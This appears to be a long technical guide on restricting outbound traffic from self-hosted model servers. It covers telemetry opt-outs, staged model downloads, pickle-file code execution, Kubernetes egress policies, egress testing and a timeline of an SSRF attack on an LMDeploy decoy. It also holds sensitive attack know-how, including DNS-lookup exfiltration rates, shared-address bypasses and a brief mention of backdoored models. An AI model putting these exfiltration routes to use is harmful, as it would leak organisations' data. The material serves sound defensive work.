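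TensorRT-LLM sends usage reports to events.gfe.nvidia.com, and setting TRTLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1 turns them off. NVIDIA's *Telemetry* lists 234 configuration settings that the PyTorch version can report, and says the reports leave out free-form text such as file paths unless the value is on a fixed list. NVIDIA states that the reports contain no prompts, outputs or model weights.

Setting the environment variable DO_NOT_TRACK=1 turns off usage reporting in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face's Python libraries and NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA library that adds safety checks around a model. It is a good default for every model server, but it must be set before the program starts. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy* warns that changing it later doesn't stop NeMo Guardrails' periodic reports. NGINX's component has a separate opt-out at installation.

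Turning these reports off and also blocking them at the firewall is better than only blocking them. vLLM runs normally when the reports are blocked, but each server makes 144 failed attempts a day. Seventy servers would add about 10,000 lines a day to the firewall log, making a real intrusion harder to see.

An upgrade can add a destination or change settings, so the owner should repeat a short recording after each one. TensorRT-LLM's reporting, for example, began as a proposal by arysef, in *User Telemetry in TensorRT LLM*, for something similar to vLLM's. The vLLM behaviour described here comes from the code of version 0.19.0, and NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.4.0*, released in August 2026, already used 0.26.0.

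**Version checks.** A serving machine rarely needs `hf`, Hugging Face's command-line tool, which looks for a newer release of itself on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, setting `HF_HUB_DISABLE_UPDATE_CHECK=1` silences the update notice.

Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, and its FAQ lists no setting to prevent this. On Linux, an administrator upgrades it by running the install script again, so updates are easier to control.

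Ollama's cloud models are a more serious concern because prompts sent to them leave the organisation, even though the caller may be using the same local server. Setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1`, or `disable_ollama_cloud` in `~/.ollama/server.json`, turns off cloud models and web search after a restart. The log should then contain the line `Ollama cloud disabled: true`. Ollama doesn't list model downloads among the features this turns off, so the owner should assume that a caller can still start a download.

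**Licence checks.** vLLM and Ollama are open source and need no licence key. Commercial packages may need one, and the owner should ask the vendor whether the product still works after a restart without internet access. NVIDIA's NIM, a set of ready-made containers for serving models, can make authentication calls when it starts, which are similar to a licence check. *AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments* (damocelj, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, warns that leaving the NVIDIA key in the deployment settings triggers an outbound call, which fails on an isolated network. The key is needed only for the download.

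**Names, time, logs and metrics.** Connections for these services should all end inside the organisation. A server with two or three fixed destinations could do without DNS by keeping their addresses in a local file, but somebody would have to update it. The server needs an accurate clock because certificates and temporary credentials are valid only for set periods. Logs may contain prompts, so a hosted logging service could receive data that self-hosting was meant to keep inside. Metrics need no outbound connection if an internal monitoring system connects to the server to collect them.

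A cloud machine that reads from object storage usually gets its credentials from the metadata service, so the service's address belongs in the list too. When one model spans several GPU machines, each should connect only to its peers. By default, vLLM uses port 14579 to transfer its cache of intermediate results and port 29500 to coordinate copies of a model, but it also opens ports whose numbers vary. If the machines share an isolated network, a rule based on their addresses is therefore more practical than one based on ports alone.

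### Moving downloads to another machine

Most external connections in the table exist to fetch something. An organisation can remove them from the serving machine by making another machine do the fetching:

1. A staging machine, which can reach the internet but holds no customer data, downloads one fixed version of the model.
2. The staging machine scans the files, rejects unwanted formats and records a SHA-256 hash of each file that remains.
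3. A person or an automated rule approves the result and copies it to an internal store.
4. The serving machine copies the files from the store, checks their hashes and starts the model server with HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 and no Hugging Face token.

In the first step, Hugging Face's `--revision` option should name a commit hash, which identifies one exact version, instead of a branch, which can change. The `--dry-run` option lists the files without downloading them. For GPT-2, a small and old model, Hugging Face's example lists 5.6 GB still to download, because the repository holds the same model in formats for several programs. The single weights file in the safetensors format is 548 MB. Adding `--include` with the necessary file names avoids downloading the other files and any risks they carry.

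The internal store can be a file share, a container registry or a storage bucket. Some teams instead run a mirror that imitates Hugging Face. Pulp, an open-source package mirror, can do this, and setting HF_ENDPOINT sends the Hugging Face library's requests to the mirror. The mirror should offer only models the organisation has approved, because fetching any model a user requests would bypass the scan.

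damocelj describes two ways to deliver the weights to an isolated Kubernetes cluster. Building them into the container image gives the software and the weights a single digest to check, but every new model then requires a new and very large image. With a private file share, many models can use the same small image, although the server needs a connection to the share. I'd choose the share for an organisation that changes models often.

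A cluster downloads container images as well as model weights. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* notes that every image in the installation has to be available internally, including those for helper containers that run before the model server. One optional helper uses a general-purpose image called `buildpack-deps:bookworm`, which a search for the model's name would not find. Kubernetes machines fetch images from outside the container, so a recording made inside the container misses these downloads.

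NVIDIA's final test is to block all egress from the NIM containers, restart the server and send it a request. The restart is essential because a running server already has its weights in memory and would pass even if it couldn't start without egress.

Staging requires someone to maintain an extra machine, and a slow import process will tempt developers to download models elsewhere. Automatically approving data-only files from known publishers would keep most imports quick and leave people to review models that come with code.

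### Model files that can run code

Staging would be worthwhile for reliability alone, but the better reason is that loading some model files runs instructions contained in them. Many older PyTorch models use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and these instructions can import and call Python functions. A malicious file can therefore call the function that runs operating-system commands and give it any command the file's author chose. Python runs that command while loading the file, before anyone sends the model a prompt.

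Pickle data is also dangerous outside model files. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* describes a flaw in how vLLM machines exchanged cached results, and notes that loading untrusted pickle data typically lets an attacker run code remotely.

The safetensors format avoids this because it contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. But a model repository can also contain Python files, for example to define an unusual architecture. Many loaders run these files only if the operator turns on `trust_remote_code`. Using safetensors weights doesn't protect the server from that code once the option is on. If a model needs the option, someone should read the code on the staging machine and keep the approved copy with the weights.

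If a scanner misses a malicious file, staging still limits the damage, because the serving machine has no download token and the file's code can reach only the few destinations on the machine's allowlist. For the same reason, the team should do any test loading on a disposable machine without credentials.

A matching hash proves only that a file is identical to the one the team approved. If the approved file was malicious, its copies will pass the check on every server. A matching hash also doesn't prove who made the model, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature helps with origin, but according to tianpan.co, no mechanism for signing weights and checking the signature at loading is in wide use. An organisation can sign its own approved list, which shows that the staging team accepted the files and that nobody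 changed them afterwards.

Hashes also can't detect a model trained to give harmful answers to certain prompts, even if the file contains no code at all.

### Cutting one server's list

Suppose the owner of gpu-07, the photo-describing server from the inventory, records its traffic for a week before making any changes. These invented results are typical of a vLLM server on one machine:

| Destination | Purpose | Owner | Decision |
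|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface.co | Check for newer model files | Model team | Remove with HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 |
| cas-bridge.xethub.hf.co | Download weights | Model team | Move to the staging machine |
| vLLM's statistics server | Usage reports | Nobody | Turn off |
| PyPI | Version check by the `hf` tool | Nobody | Uninstall the tool |
| Public Linux package site | Operating-system updates | Infrastructure team | Replace with updated machine images |
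| Hosted monitoring service | Metrics | Operations team | Let an internal system collect them |
| Public time server | Set the clock | Infrastructure team | Replace with the internal time server |
| Internal DNS resolver | Look up names | Network team | Keep |
| Internal log collector | Store logs | Security team | Keep |
| Photo store | Fetch photographs for callers | Support tools team | Keep |

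While answering requests, the server needs to reach only the DNS resolver, time server, log collector and photo store. Requests that give photo addresses outside that store need separate controls. Whenever it starts, the server also needs to reach the internal model store and, if that store is a cloud bucket, the metadata service. Because the server restarts automatically, the owner can't easily block those connections between starts.

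The inventory record shown earlier lists only the photo store and the model store. That is enough if one common rule gives every machine access to DNS, time and log servers, because the record then has to list only the connections specific to this server. Each entry should also name its port, so that permission to fetch photographs on port 443 doesn't also allow a login on port 22.

If nobody will take responsibility for a destination, the server's owner should block it on a test copy of the server and watch the copy for a week. This may take longer than asking the vendor for a list, but vendors have a reason to make their lists broad, since customers call support when an entry is missing and not when one is unnecessary.

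Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* gives exact names for many of Hugging Face's and NVIDIA's servers, but weakens the list by also including `*.cloudfront.net`. CloudFront is AWS's content-delivery network, which serves files for many unrelated customers. Anyone with an AWS account can get an address ending in cloudfront.net and put their own server behind it. If gpu-07's owner added that entry to its allowlist after removing seven outside destinations, the server could connect to thousands of others, and malicious code could send stolen prompts to an attacker's CloudFront address.

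Cloudera's list also includes an NVIDIA telemetry server and one project's page on GitHub. A firewall that can read only the hostname of an encrypted site can't limit a connection to one page, so the GitHub entry would open all of github.com. Even an exact entry for huggingface.co allows uploads as well as downloads, so an attacker can send stolen data to their own account there. These entries belong on the staging machine, which holds no prompts or customer photographs.

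## Blocking the rest on the network and testing the block

The photo-describing server on gpu-07 now needs only a few internal destinations, but it can still connect to any address on the internet. An allowlist in an inventory record doesn't block traffic, so a firewall, a proxy or the network's layout has to block every other connection, and someone has to test that it does.

### Where to put the block

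The location of a block determines who can switch it off and what it can match a connection against.

| Mechanism | Where it acts | What it can match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host firewall | The model server's own operating system | Address, port and the user account running the program | An intruder with administrator rights can switch it off |
| Cloud security group | The provider's network, outside the machine | Address and port | No domain names; a stolen cloud account may be able to edit it |
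| Subnet with no internet route, plus private links to storage | Routing tables | Destination network; some links can also name storage buckets | Everything from outside has to come through another machine |
| Kubernetes NetworkPolicy | The network plugin on each machine in the cluster | Pod labels, namespaces, addresses and ports | No domain names and no logs |
| Policy by domain name | The same plugin, plus a DNS proxy | Addresses learned from DNS replies | Unrelated sites can share an address |
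| Egress proxy | A separate machine | The client's identity and the hostname it requests | Programs can ignore it unless a firewall blocks direct connections |
| Physical separation | No cable or radio link to other networks | Nothing; there is no connection | People have to carry updates in |

CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) describes a design that enforces default deny in several layers, including hosts, applications, virtualisation platforms and network devices. The design starts from the assumption that intruders are already inside the network, so each block should limit how far they can get. For a model server, that means blocking outbound traffic with at least two mechanisms, one of them outside the machine.

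A single machine needs a host firewall and a second block outside the machine, either in a cloud security group or on the office router. The host firewall can restrict one program by its user account, which a router can't do. Linux treats a Docker container's connections as forwarded traffic, so a rule on the machine's own outgoing traffic has no effect on a model server in Docker's default network. The administrator has to put the rule in DOCKER-USER, a set of firewall rules that Docker reserves for this purpose.

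For a cluster, the best combination is NetworkPolicy for the pods and a subnet with no internet route for the machines they run on. The subnet stops internet connections that the policies miss. The servers then need a private link, which connects the subnet to the provider's storage service without crossing the internet. On AWS, a customer can attach a policy that limits the link to named buckets. On Azure, Microsoft describes adding subnet identifiers to the storage account's firewall. If that firewall accepts no other networks, someone who steals storage credentials from a server can't use them from elsewhere.

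A regulated site, such as a defence contractor, can physically separate the servers if everyone who uses the model works on site. Otherwise, it should use a subnet that has no internet route and that callers can reach only through the gateway. Physical separation is easy to audit, but it delays patches, and a single engineer can break it by connecting a phone to a server to download a file.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by the NSA and six other agencies from five countries, is mainly for organisations that run other developers' AI systems on their own premises or in private clouds. It recommends firewalls with allowlists, hardened containers or virtual machines, and a separate, highly restricted zone for model weights. It also recommends disabling hardware communication features that the weight storage doesn't need.

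### How Stripe filters its own traffic

Stripe, a payments company, sends web requests to addresses outside its network, including webhooks, which notify a customer's system of events such as a payment. An attacker could try to use those requests to scan Stripe's internal machines. Stripe's *Smokescreen* is the company's published egress proxy, which carries most of its traffic to the outside world. A typical connection works like this:

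1. The client connects to Smokescreen and presents a certificate, which Smokescreen checks against its trusted authorities and revocation lists.
2. Smokescreen reads the client's name from the certificate and finds that client's list of permitted hostnames.
3. The client asks for a connection to a particular host. If the host isn't on the list, Smokescreen refuses.
4. Smokescreen looks up the host's address itself and refuses if the address is internal.
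5. It opens the connection and relays the data.

Each service can therefore have its own list, and two sites that share an IP address remain separate entries. *You should know about Server-Side Request Forgery* recommends Smokescreen based on experience at Fly.io, a cloud hosting company that also uses it. Neither company gives figures for attacks stopped, so their accounts are evidence that the approach is workable, but not of how much it reduces risk.

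Smokescreen checks the hostname exactly as the client wrote it. If an operator blocks `malicious.com` by name but leaves a client's policy open, the client can still reach the site by its IP address. Stripe therefore recommends using allowlists rather than blocklists and setting separate rules for IP addresses.

The proxy can only restrict traffic that programs send through it. Operators usually configure programs to use the proxy with an environment variable, which malicious code can ignore. The firewall must block the server from connecting directly to any destination that should be reached through the proxy.

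For gpu-07, ordinary firewall rules are simpler because its remaining destinations are all internal, and Smokescreen blocks internal addresses unless the operator allows them. The proxy is more useful for the staging machine, which has to download from Hugging Face.

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide to securing a protocol that connects models to outside tools, recommends an outgoing proxy that filters by specific URLs and access methods. Smokescreen's hostname check can't do this. To read the full URL and method on an encrypted connection, the proxy must decrypt the traffic, using a certificate that the client trusts. Such a proxy could let the staging machine download from huggingface.co but refuse uploads. It could also read every access token that passes through, so the organisation would have to protect the proxy as carefully as the servers behind it.

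### A complete Kubernetes example

Suppose the photo-describing model outgrows gpu-07 and the support tools team moves it to a Kubernetes cluster, where two pods on separate GPU machines share it. The team puts the pods in a namespace called `model-serving`. This first policy denies all egress there:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: serving-deny-egress
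  namespace: model-serving
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
```

The empty braces select every pod in the namespace. The second policy permits what the photo server needs:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: photo-chat-egress
  namespace: model-serving
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: photo-chat}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
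  # Name resolution
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  # Model store and photo store
  - to:
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.0.8.10/32}
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.0.8.20/32}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
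  # Log collector
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: logging}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: log-collector}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 24224}
  # Peers that share the model
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: photo-chat}
```

DNS needs its own rule because default deny blocks it too. In that rule, `namespaceSelector` and `podSelector` belong to one list item, so a destination has to match both. An extra dash before `podSelector` would create two items, and the rule would then permit traffic to every pod in `kube-system` and to any pod labelled `kube-dns` in `model-serving`. The Kubernetes documentation recommends running `kubectl describe` to see how the cluster has interpreted a policy.

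The stores are outside the cluster and have fixed addresses, so IP blocks can identify them. A `/32` block covers exactly one address. IP blocks are a bad way to identify pods because pod addresses change.

The logging rule is needed only if the model server sends its own logs. In many clusters, a separate program on each machine collects whatever the containers print, so the team can delete the rule.

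The peer rule lists no ports because vLLM opens some whose numbers vary. It selects pods only in the same namespace.

The time server on gpu-07's list needs no rule here because containers use the clock of the machine they run on. That machine also downloads the container images, so its own firewall or subnet rules control both connections. If the model store were a cloud bucket, the pods might also need access to the metadata service.

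The cluster permits a connection if any policy that applies to the pod permits it, regardless of the order of the policies. The first policy permits nothing, so the photo server's pods can make only the connections that the second permits. A standard NetworkPolicy can't contain a rule that denies a destination. If a developer adds a policy that lets these pods connect to every address, adding a stricter policy won't restore the block. Only a few people should therefore have permission to create or edit policies in this namespace.

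For one pod to connect to another, the sender's egress rules and the receiver's ingress rules must both allow it. If an ingress policy protects the log collector, that policy must allow connections from the photo server. Replies to the gateway need no egress rule.

NetworkPolicy can't stop a pod from connecting to the machine it runs on, so malicious code in the pod can reach any administration tool that listens there without a password.

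### Why a standard policy cannot name a domain

A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy can't match a destination by domain name. It works only with IP addresses and ports, and a program looks up the name before it opens a connection, so the packet headers contain the address but not the name. A policy can describe a destination as a set of pods, a namespace or a block of addresses. The name often appears in the opening message of an encrypted connection, but NetworkPolicy doesn't handle anything that depends on encryption, so filtering on that name requires another tool.

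Cilium, a widely used network plugin, gets around this by reading DNS replies, as its *Layer 3 Policies* explains. Suppose a policy permits `models.example.com`. When a pod looks up that name, the request passes through a DNS proxy that Cilium runs on the same machine. The reply gives 203.0.113.40, and Cilium adds a rule that permits this address. The pod can now connect to `models.example.com` and to every other site at that address.

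The method also makes name lookups depend on Cilium's program, so a pod that needs DNS may fail when that program is down. According to *CFP-28427*, a proposal for improving Cilium (Callendrello and Wicki, 2024), names for large storage services such as Amazon's S3 return large, constantly changing sets of addresses, which increased Cilium's memory use. By default, Cilium keeps up to 50 addresses per name for each pod and discards the oldest unused ones.

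Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* explains that Google's domain policies refuse new connections to an address once the DNS record has expired. A model server that looks up its photo store only at start-up and keeps reusing the address could therefore work at first and fail later. Traffic is also allowed if either a domain policy or a standard one permits it, so a broad address rule makes a narrow domain rule pointless.

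Tigera's *DNS policy*, for the Calico plugin, warns that all pods on a machine share one cache of names and addresses. Domain rules for Calico's egress gateways can therefore work intermittently, depending on what another pod has recently looked up. Microsoft warns that pods under domain policies on Azure may slow down above 1,000 requests per second.

The photo server avoids these problems because its destinations have fixed internal addresses. Cilium could still help the team because its own policy format includes deny rules, which override any rule that allows the same connection.

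### Turning the rules on

The example starts with default deny because that makes the rules easier to understand, but the team should apply it last. Default deny affects every pod in the namespace and would break each server whose list of allowed connections is incomplete. The team can start with the photo server's own policy, because Kubernetes blocks a pod's unlisted outbound connections as soon as any egress policy selects the pod.

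1. Log what the new rules would block, without blocking it.
2. Review every logged destination with the server's owner.
3. Enforce the rules on one service and restart it while its owner is available.
4. Extend them to similar services, then apply default deny to the whole namespace.
5. Give every later exception an expiry date.

Standard NetworkPolicy can't log connections, so the first step needs another tool. Cilium has an audit mode, and cloud flow logs work with any network plugin. Smokescreen has three settings for each client: "open" permits everything, "report" permits everything and warns about unlisted hosts, and "enforce" refuses unlisted hosts. Databricks, a data and AI platform, has a similar dry-run mode for its model-serving product. According to Elisity, which sells a tool for simulating such rules, CISA's guide also recommends testing in "permissive mode" first.

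Two weeks of logs will usually cover a restart and most scheduled jobs, but covering a monthly job takes a month of logs. The log-only period should have an end date because it doesn't stop an intruder. A connection that nobody can explain, such as one to a public callback service, may be a sign of a break-in, and the security team should investigate it before anyone adds it to an allowlist.

The first service blocked should be one that people use, so that someone notices what breaks. It should be restarted with an empty model cache after the block is applied. The restart also matters for security, because Kubernetes lets each network plugin decide whether a new policy cuts existing connections, and a connection that the policy forbids may otherwise remain open.

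Exceptions can gradually make an allowlist useless. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), from six agencies in five countries, warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists can give AI agents more access than intended. In Kubernetes, the team can write each exception as a separate policy and put its expiry date in an annotation, a free-form note attached to the policy. Kubernetes won't act on that date, so a daily job has to delete expired policies. Kubernetes combines the permissions from all policies, so deleting one exception leaves the other rules intact. The team should then restart the affected pods to close any connections that the exception had permitted.

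An exception request needs a destination, a port, a reason and the name of the person who approved it. In an emergency, the on-call engineer could grant a 24-hour exception and have a colleague review it the next day. Smokescreen has an option to disable its "open" setting, which permits all traffic, so that a hurried engineer can't use it.

The same six agencies suggest human approval for actions where an agent's mistake would have serious consequences, and give network egress as an example. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. A model server may open thousands of connections a day, so people can't approve each one, but they can apply the same principle by approving each new destination. Because the agent shouldn't decide when approval is necessary, a server whose model can run code should never hold credentials that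 can edit its own allowlist.

### What the block costs

The first problem a team notices after blocking traffic is often a server that won't start. The photo server may run for three months under the new rules, then restart overnight and fail because it needs a file from a blocked site. Regular restarts during working hours reveal such problems while staff are available to fix them.

A new pod can also fail to start even when the list is correct, because Kubernetes may block all its connections for a few seconds before applying the rules that permit some of them. The Kubernetes documentation suggests adding an init container, a helper that runs before the main program, to wait until the necessary destinations respond.

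Baseten, which runs models for its customers, lets them restrict each model's egress. For some deployments, its upload tool warns the customer if the configuration needs a host missing from the allowlist. An organisation can add the same check to its own deployment scripts.

Debugging takes longer as well. When a firewall silently drops a packet, the program waits until it times out, and the engineer on call may spend an hour investigating a "slow" server. For internal machines, it is better for the firewall to reject the connection with an immediate error. Smokescreen can add a custom message to its refusals, which could link to the exception form. Engineers also can't download diagnostic tools to a restricted server, so the internal registry should hold a container image that includes them.

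Someone also has to update the rules when a store moves. If 70 servers each have the same five kinds of destination as gpu-07, separate lists would contain 350 entries. Putting DNS, time and logging in one common rule leaves 140 entries in the separate lists, each with an owner in the inventory. Changes can also be slow. Baseten requires a new deployment for every change to a list, which leaves a clear record but is awkward when a change is urgent, especially at night.

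Patching comes first for a server that strangers can reach. Egress rules are still worth the time, even if they only matter after a break-in, because attackers can exploit a new flaw before most organisations patch it, as they did with LMDeploy, and no patch helps against a malicious model file. An organisation with only one or two servers can get most of the benefit from a subnet with no internet route and one private storage link, which need little upkeep.

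### Testing whether the block holds

A connection may fail because the firewall blocked it or because the destination was down. To tell which, the team needs its own test server outside the network, with IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and a test domain whose name server logs every lookup. The team should run each test first from an unrestricted machine, where the test should succeed, and then from the model server, where it should fail. In Kubernetes, the tester can attach a temporary debug container to the real pod, which shares its network and policies with the container.

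| Possible failure | Test | Result that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The network plugin ignores policies | Connect from the pod to the test server's IPv4 address | The connection opens |
| A pod uses the host network | Find pods with `hostNetwork: true` and repeat the test from each | The connection opens |
| Nobody has filtered IPv6 | Connect to the test server's IPv6 address | The connection opens |
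| GPU links bypass the host firewall | Run an RDMA speed test to a machine outside the server's group | Data arrives |
| DNS queries carry data out | Look up a random name under the test domain | The name appears in the name server's log |
| A domain rule permits a shared IP address | Connect to a permitted address but request another site there | The other site answers |
| An attacker has an account at a permitted storage provider | Upload a harmless file to an unrelated account | The file arrives |

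Kubernetes accepts a NetworkPolicy even if the cluster's network plugin can't enforce it. The policy still appears in every listing but has no effect. An auditor who only reads the configuration would approve this cluster, so the connection test is essential.

A pod on the host network uses its machine's address, and operators sometimes choose this for GPU work because it is faster. Most network plugins can't distinguish such a pod's traffic from the machine's, so they don't enforce network policies that select the pod. The cluster should reject these pods outside approved namespaces, and a security group or a subnet with no internet route should restrict the machines that run them.

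**IPv6.** On Linux, the older `iptables` command filters only IPv4, and IPv6 needs separate rules, so a machine may have a strict firewall for IPv4 and none for IPv6. Products can have the same gap. Baseten's address list accepts only public IPv4 ranges, so its customers should also test whether IPv6 traffic is blocked.

**GPU links.** Clusters that split a model across machines often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card copy data straight into another machine's memory. The data bypasses the operating system, where the host firewall and most network plugins do their filtering. Kubernetes guarantees only that a deny-all policy blocks TCP, UDP and SCTP, so the tester should also try a ping, which uses ICMP.

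The usual RDMA speed tests start by opening a TCP connection. The tester has to permit that connection temporarily, or the test will fail even when the RDMA link is open. If data gets through over RDMA, the fix is to separate the groups on the network switches, using partitions on InfiniBand or access lists on Ethernet.

**DNS queries.** The example policy for the photo server lets its pods look up any name through the cluster's DNS service, which normally forwards queries about outside domains to the internet. Malicious code can send out data inside the names it looks up, as in the LiteLLM attack. A domain name has at most 253 characters, which leaves room for about 150 bytes of data, enough for an API key. A megabyte of customer records takes about 7,000 lookups, or just over a minute at 100 per second. The method is far too slow for large model weights.

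The remedy is a resolver that answers only for names on an approved list. Cilium can enforce such a list, but the example in its documentation permits lookups of every name, so a team that copies it will still have the weakness. On AWS, security groups don't filter lookups sent to Amazon's built-in resolver, which works even from a subnet with no internet route, so customers need AWS's separate DNS firewall.

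**Shared addresses.** Baseten documents that its software looks up each permitted domain and permits the resulting IP addresses, without inspecting the hostname in the request. Every S3 bucket in a region uses the same pool of addresses, so a customer who permits one bucket may also permit the others. Databricks gives a similar warning about its domain filter. To test for this, the team can permit one of its buckets and request another in the same region. For ordinary websites, the team can use curl's `--resolve` option to send a request for a blocked site to a permitted site's address.

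Baseten's documentation describes two more ways the block can fail. If a customer has enabled Baseten's delivery proxy, requests through it can reach anything the proxy serves, whatever the allowlists contain. Setting both allowlists to `null` blocks all egress, but setting the section that contains them to `null` restores the default, which permits any host on ports 80 and 443. A reviewer could easily miss this difference when reading the file but would find it with a connection test.

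Even a filter that reads hostnames correctly can't separate traffic to an attacker's account from permitted traffic when every customer of a service uses the same hostname, as on huggingface.co. Storage services that give each bucket its own hostname are only partly better, because a program may be able to name the permitted bucket to the proxy and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection.

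The test therefore needs an account unconnected to the organisation, with its own credentials and bucket. If the upload succeeds, the organisation should send storage traffic through a private link whose policy allows access only to its own buckets, and block every other path to the provider. The application should check which addresses callers ask the server to fetch, because neither this policy nor a hostname filter does.

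### How often to test

The IPv4, IPv6 and DNS tests take seconds, so a scheduled job can run them every day in each namespace and alert someone if a connection succeeds. The team should run the full set of tests every quarter and after any change to the firewall, the network plugin, the cluster version or the GPU network. A new namespace or subnet needs the full set before it handles real data.

These tests cover only known servers, so the search for unrecorded ones has to continue. In its guide to MCP, the NSA recommends regular network scans for open outbound paths and missing logins. It suggests comparing each report with the last, because such servers may change ports. For systems ready to deploy, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends hiring outside experts for audits and penetration tests. Once a year is a reasonable interval for a server that handles customer data.

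Someone also has to read the log of blocked connections regularly between tests. NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar* gives the example of a system that blocks a device's attempt to reach data outside its permitted scope and raises an alert. The daily test can also check the logging, because each blocked attempt should appear in the log. If a test connection fails but leaves no entry, the team won't see an intruder's failed attempts either.

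## Controlling the requests a server makes for its callers

The network rules now limit gpu-07 to a few destinations, but its callers still choose which addresses it tries to fetch. A careless or malicious caller can submit the address of the model store, a database on the same machine or the metadata service instead of the address of a photograph.

### Why model servers are prone to request forgery

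Many model servers copy the format of OpenAI's API, which lets a chat message contain the web address of an image instead of the image itself. The server downloads the image and passes it to the model. Some servers do the same for audio and video, and vLLM can also open files on the server's disk if the operator permits it.

Model servers that read images commonly fetch them from addresses that users supply, which most web applications have little reason to do. This leaves the servers open to server-side request forgery (SSRF) until someone restricts which addresses they can fetch. A model server may also have a cloud role that can read models and training data, and it may share its host with a cache or database that has no password because nobody expected outsiders to reach it.

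A caller can work out which internal services exist by comparing errors and delays, even without seeing the downloaded content. A closed port usually produces an immediate error, a firewall that drops packets causes a long wait, and a database that answers in its own protocol produces a different error.

### The attack on an LMDeploy decoy

LMDeploy is a program from Shanghai AI Laboratory that serves language models, including ones that read images. OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, reports that before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy's `load_image()` function downloaded from any web address without checking whether it led to an internal machine.

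Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy with the flaw, which the company's researchers put online shortly after the advisory appeared. GitHub added the advisory to its main database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026, and the first attempt came 12 hours and 31 minutes later. The researchers found no public exploit code from before the attack, but the advisory named the affected file, the parameter and the missing check. They suspect that attackers use AI models to turn such advisories into working exploits, though nothing shows that this attacker did.

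The 12-hour figure would be about 84 hours if counted from 18 April, when LMDeploy's developers published the advisory in their own repository. Sysdig doesn't count from that date because repository advisories are not easy to search. A team can still follow the repository of each program in its inventory, which here would have given it three more days of warning.

The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes:

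| Time (UTC) | Request | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35 | Fetch the machine's credentials from the metadata service | Get into the cloud account |
| 03:37 | Fetch from port 6379 on the server itself | Look for Redis, a database often used as a cache |
| 03:41 | Fetch from a public callback service | Confirm that the server can reach the internet |
| 03:41 | Open the home page, read the list of routes and send a prompt with no image | Learn what else the server offers |
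| 03:42 | Call a route that disconnects two LMDeploy engines | Disrupt a model split across machines |
| 03:43 | Fetch from ports 8080, 3306 and 80 on the server itself | Look for an administration page, a MySQL database and a website |

The attacker only tried ports on the server itself, though Sysdig's researchers call this a port scan of the internal network. The attacker could have used the same flaw to reach other machines.

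Because the target was a decoy, the case shows what an attacker tried and how quickly, but not what the attack would have gained. The researchers write that one successful fetch from the metadata service can compromise the cloud account. But the credentials would also have to get back to the caller, and an image loader would normally reject them because they are text. Sysdig doesn't report recovering credentials this way. An operator should still assume it is possible, because some programs include the rejected content in their error messages.

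Attackers have also used SSRF against real systems. In *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, Arghire (2026) reports that hackers were using an SSRF flaw in MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments and managing models, to steal credentials and secrets.

LMDeploy's small user base didn't protect it from attack. It had 7,798 stars on GitHub, about a tenth as many as better-known model servers, and its flaw wasn't in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A team that patched only popular software, or only flaws in the catalogue, would not have patched LMDeploy promptly.

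### Which defence stops which request

No single defence in this table covers all ten requests against every kind of caller:

| Defence | Metadata service | Ports on the server itself | Callback service | Route list and disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy 0.12.3 | Stops it | Stops it | Probably not | No |
| Required session tokens for metadata | Stops it | No | No | No |
| Default deny on the network | Depends on where the rule acts | No | Stops the connection | No |
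| Gateway that requires a login and forwards only chat requests | Stops strangers | Stops strangers | Stops strangers | Stops it |
| Gateway that removes media addresses | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No |

The patched version of LMDeploy blocks requests to internal addresses. A callback service has a public address, so this kind of check would probably allow a request to it, and the attacker would still learn that the server can make outbound connections.

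Sysdig recommends restricting egress with security groups, which would have blocked the callback connection. But AWS security groups don't filter traffic to the metadata service, so they wouldn't have stopped the attacker's first request. A host firewall can block that request, and a Kubernetes egress policy usually can too.

A firewall outside the machine can't inspect or block requests that the machine sends to itself. The best protection for a Redis or MySQL database is to require a password and move it to another machine. In Kubernetes, it should at least be in a separate pod, because containers in the same pod share localhost.

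Requiring a login keeps out strangers, but an employee or an application with a stolen key could still send the six requests that made the server fetch something. Removing media addresses from requests at the gateway works against those callers too, but the chatbot then needs another way to send photographs.

### vLLM's five repairs

vLLM's developers chose a different defence, a list of hostnames from which the server may fetch media. Between October 2025 and August 2026 they published five related flaws, four of them ways around that list:

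| Published | Flaw | What went wrong | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-6242 | Nothing limited which hosts callers could name | 0.11.0 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2026-24779 | The checker and the downloader read the same address differently | 0.14.1 or 0.15.1 |
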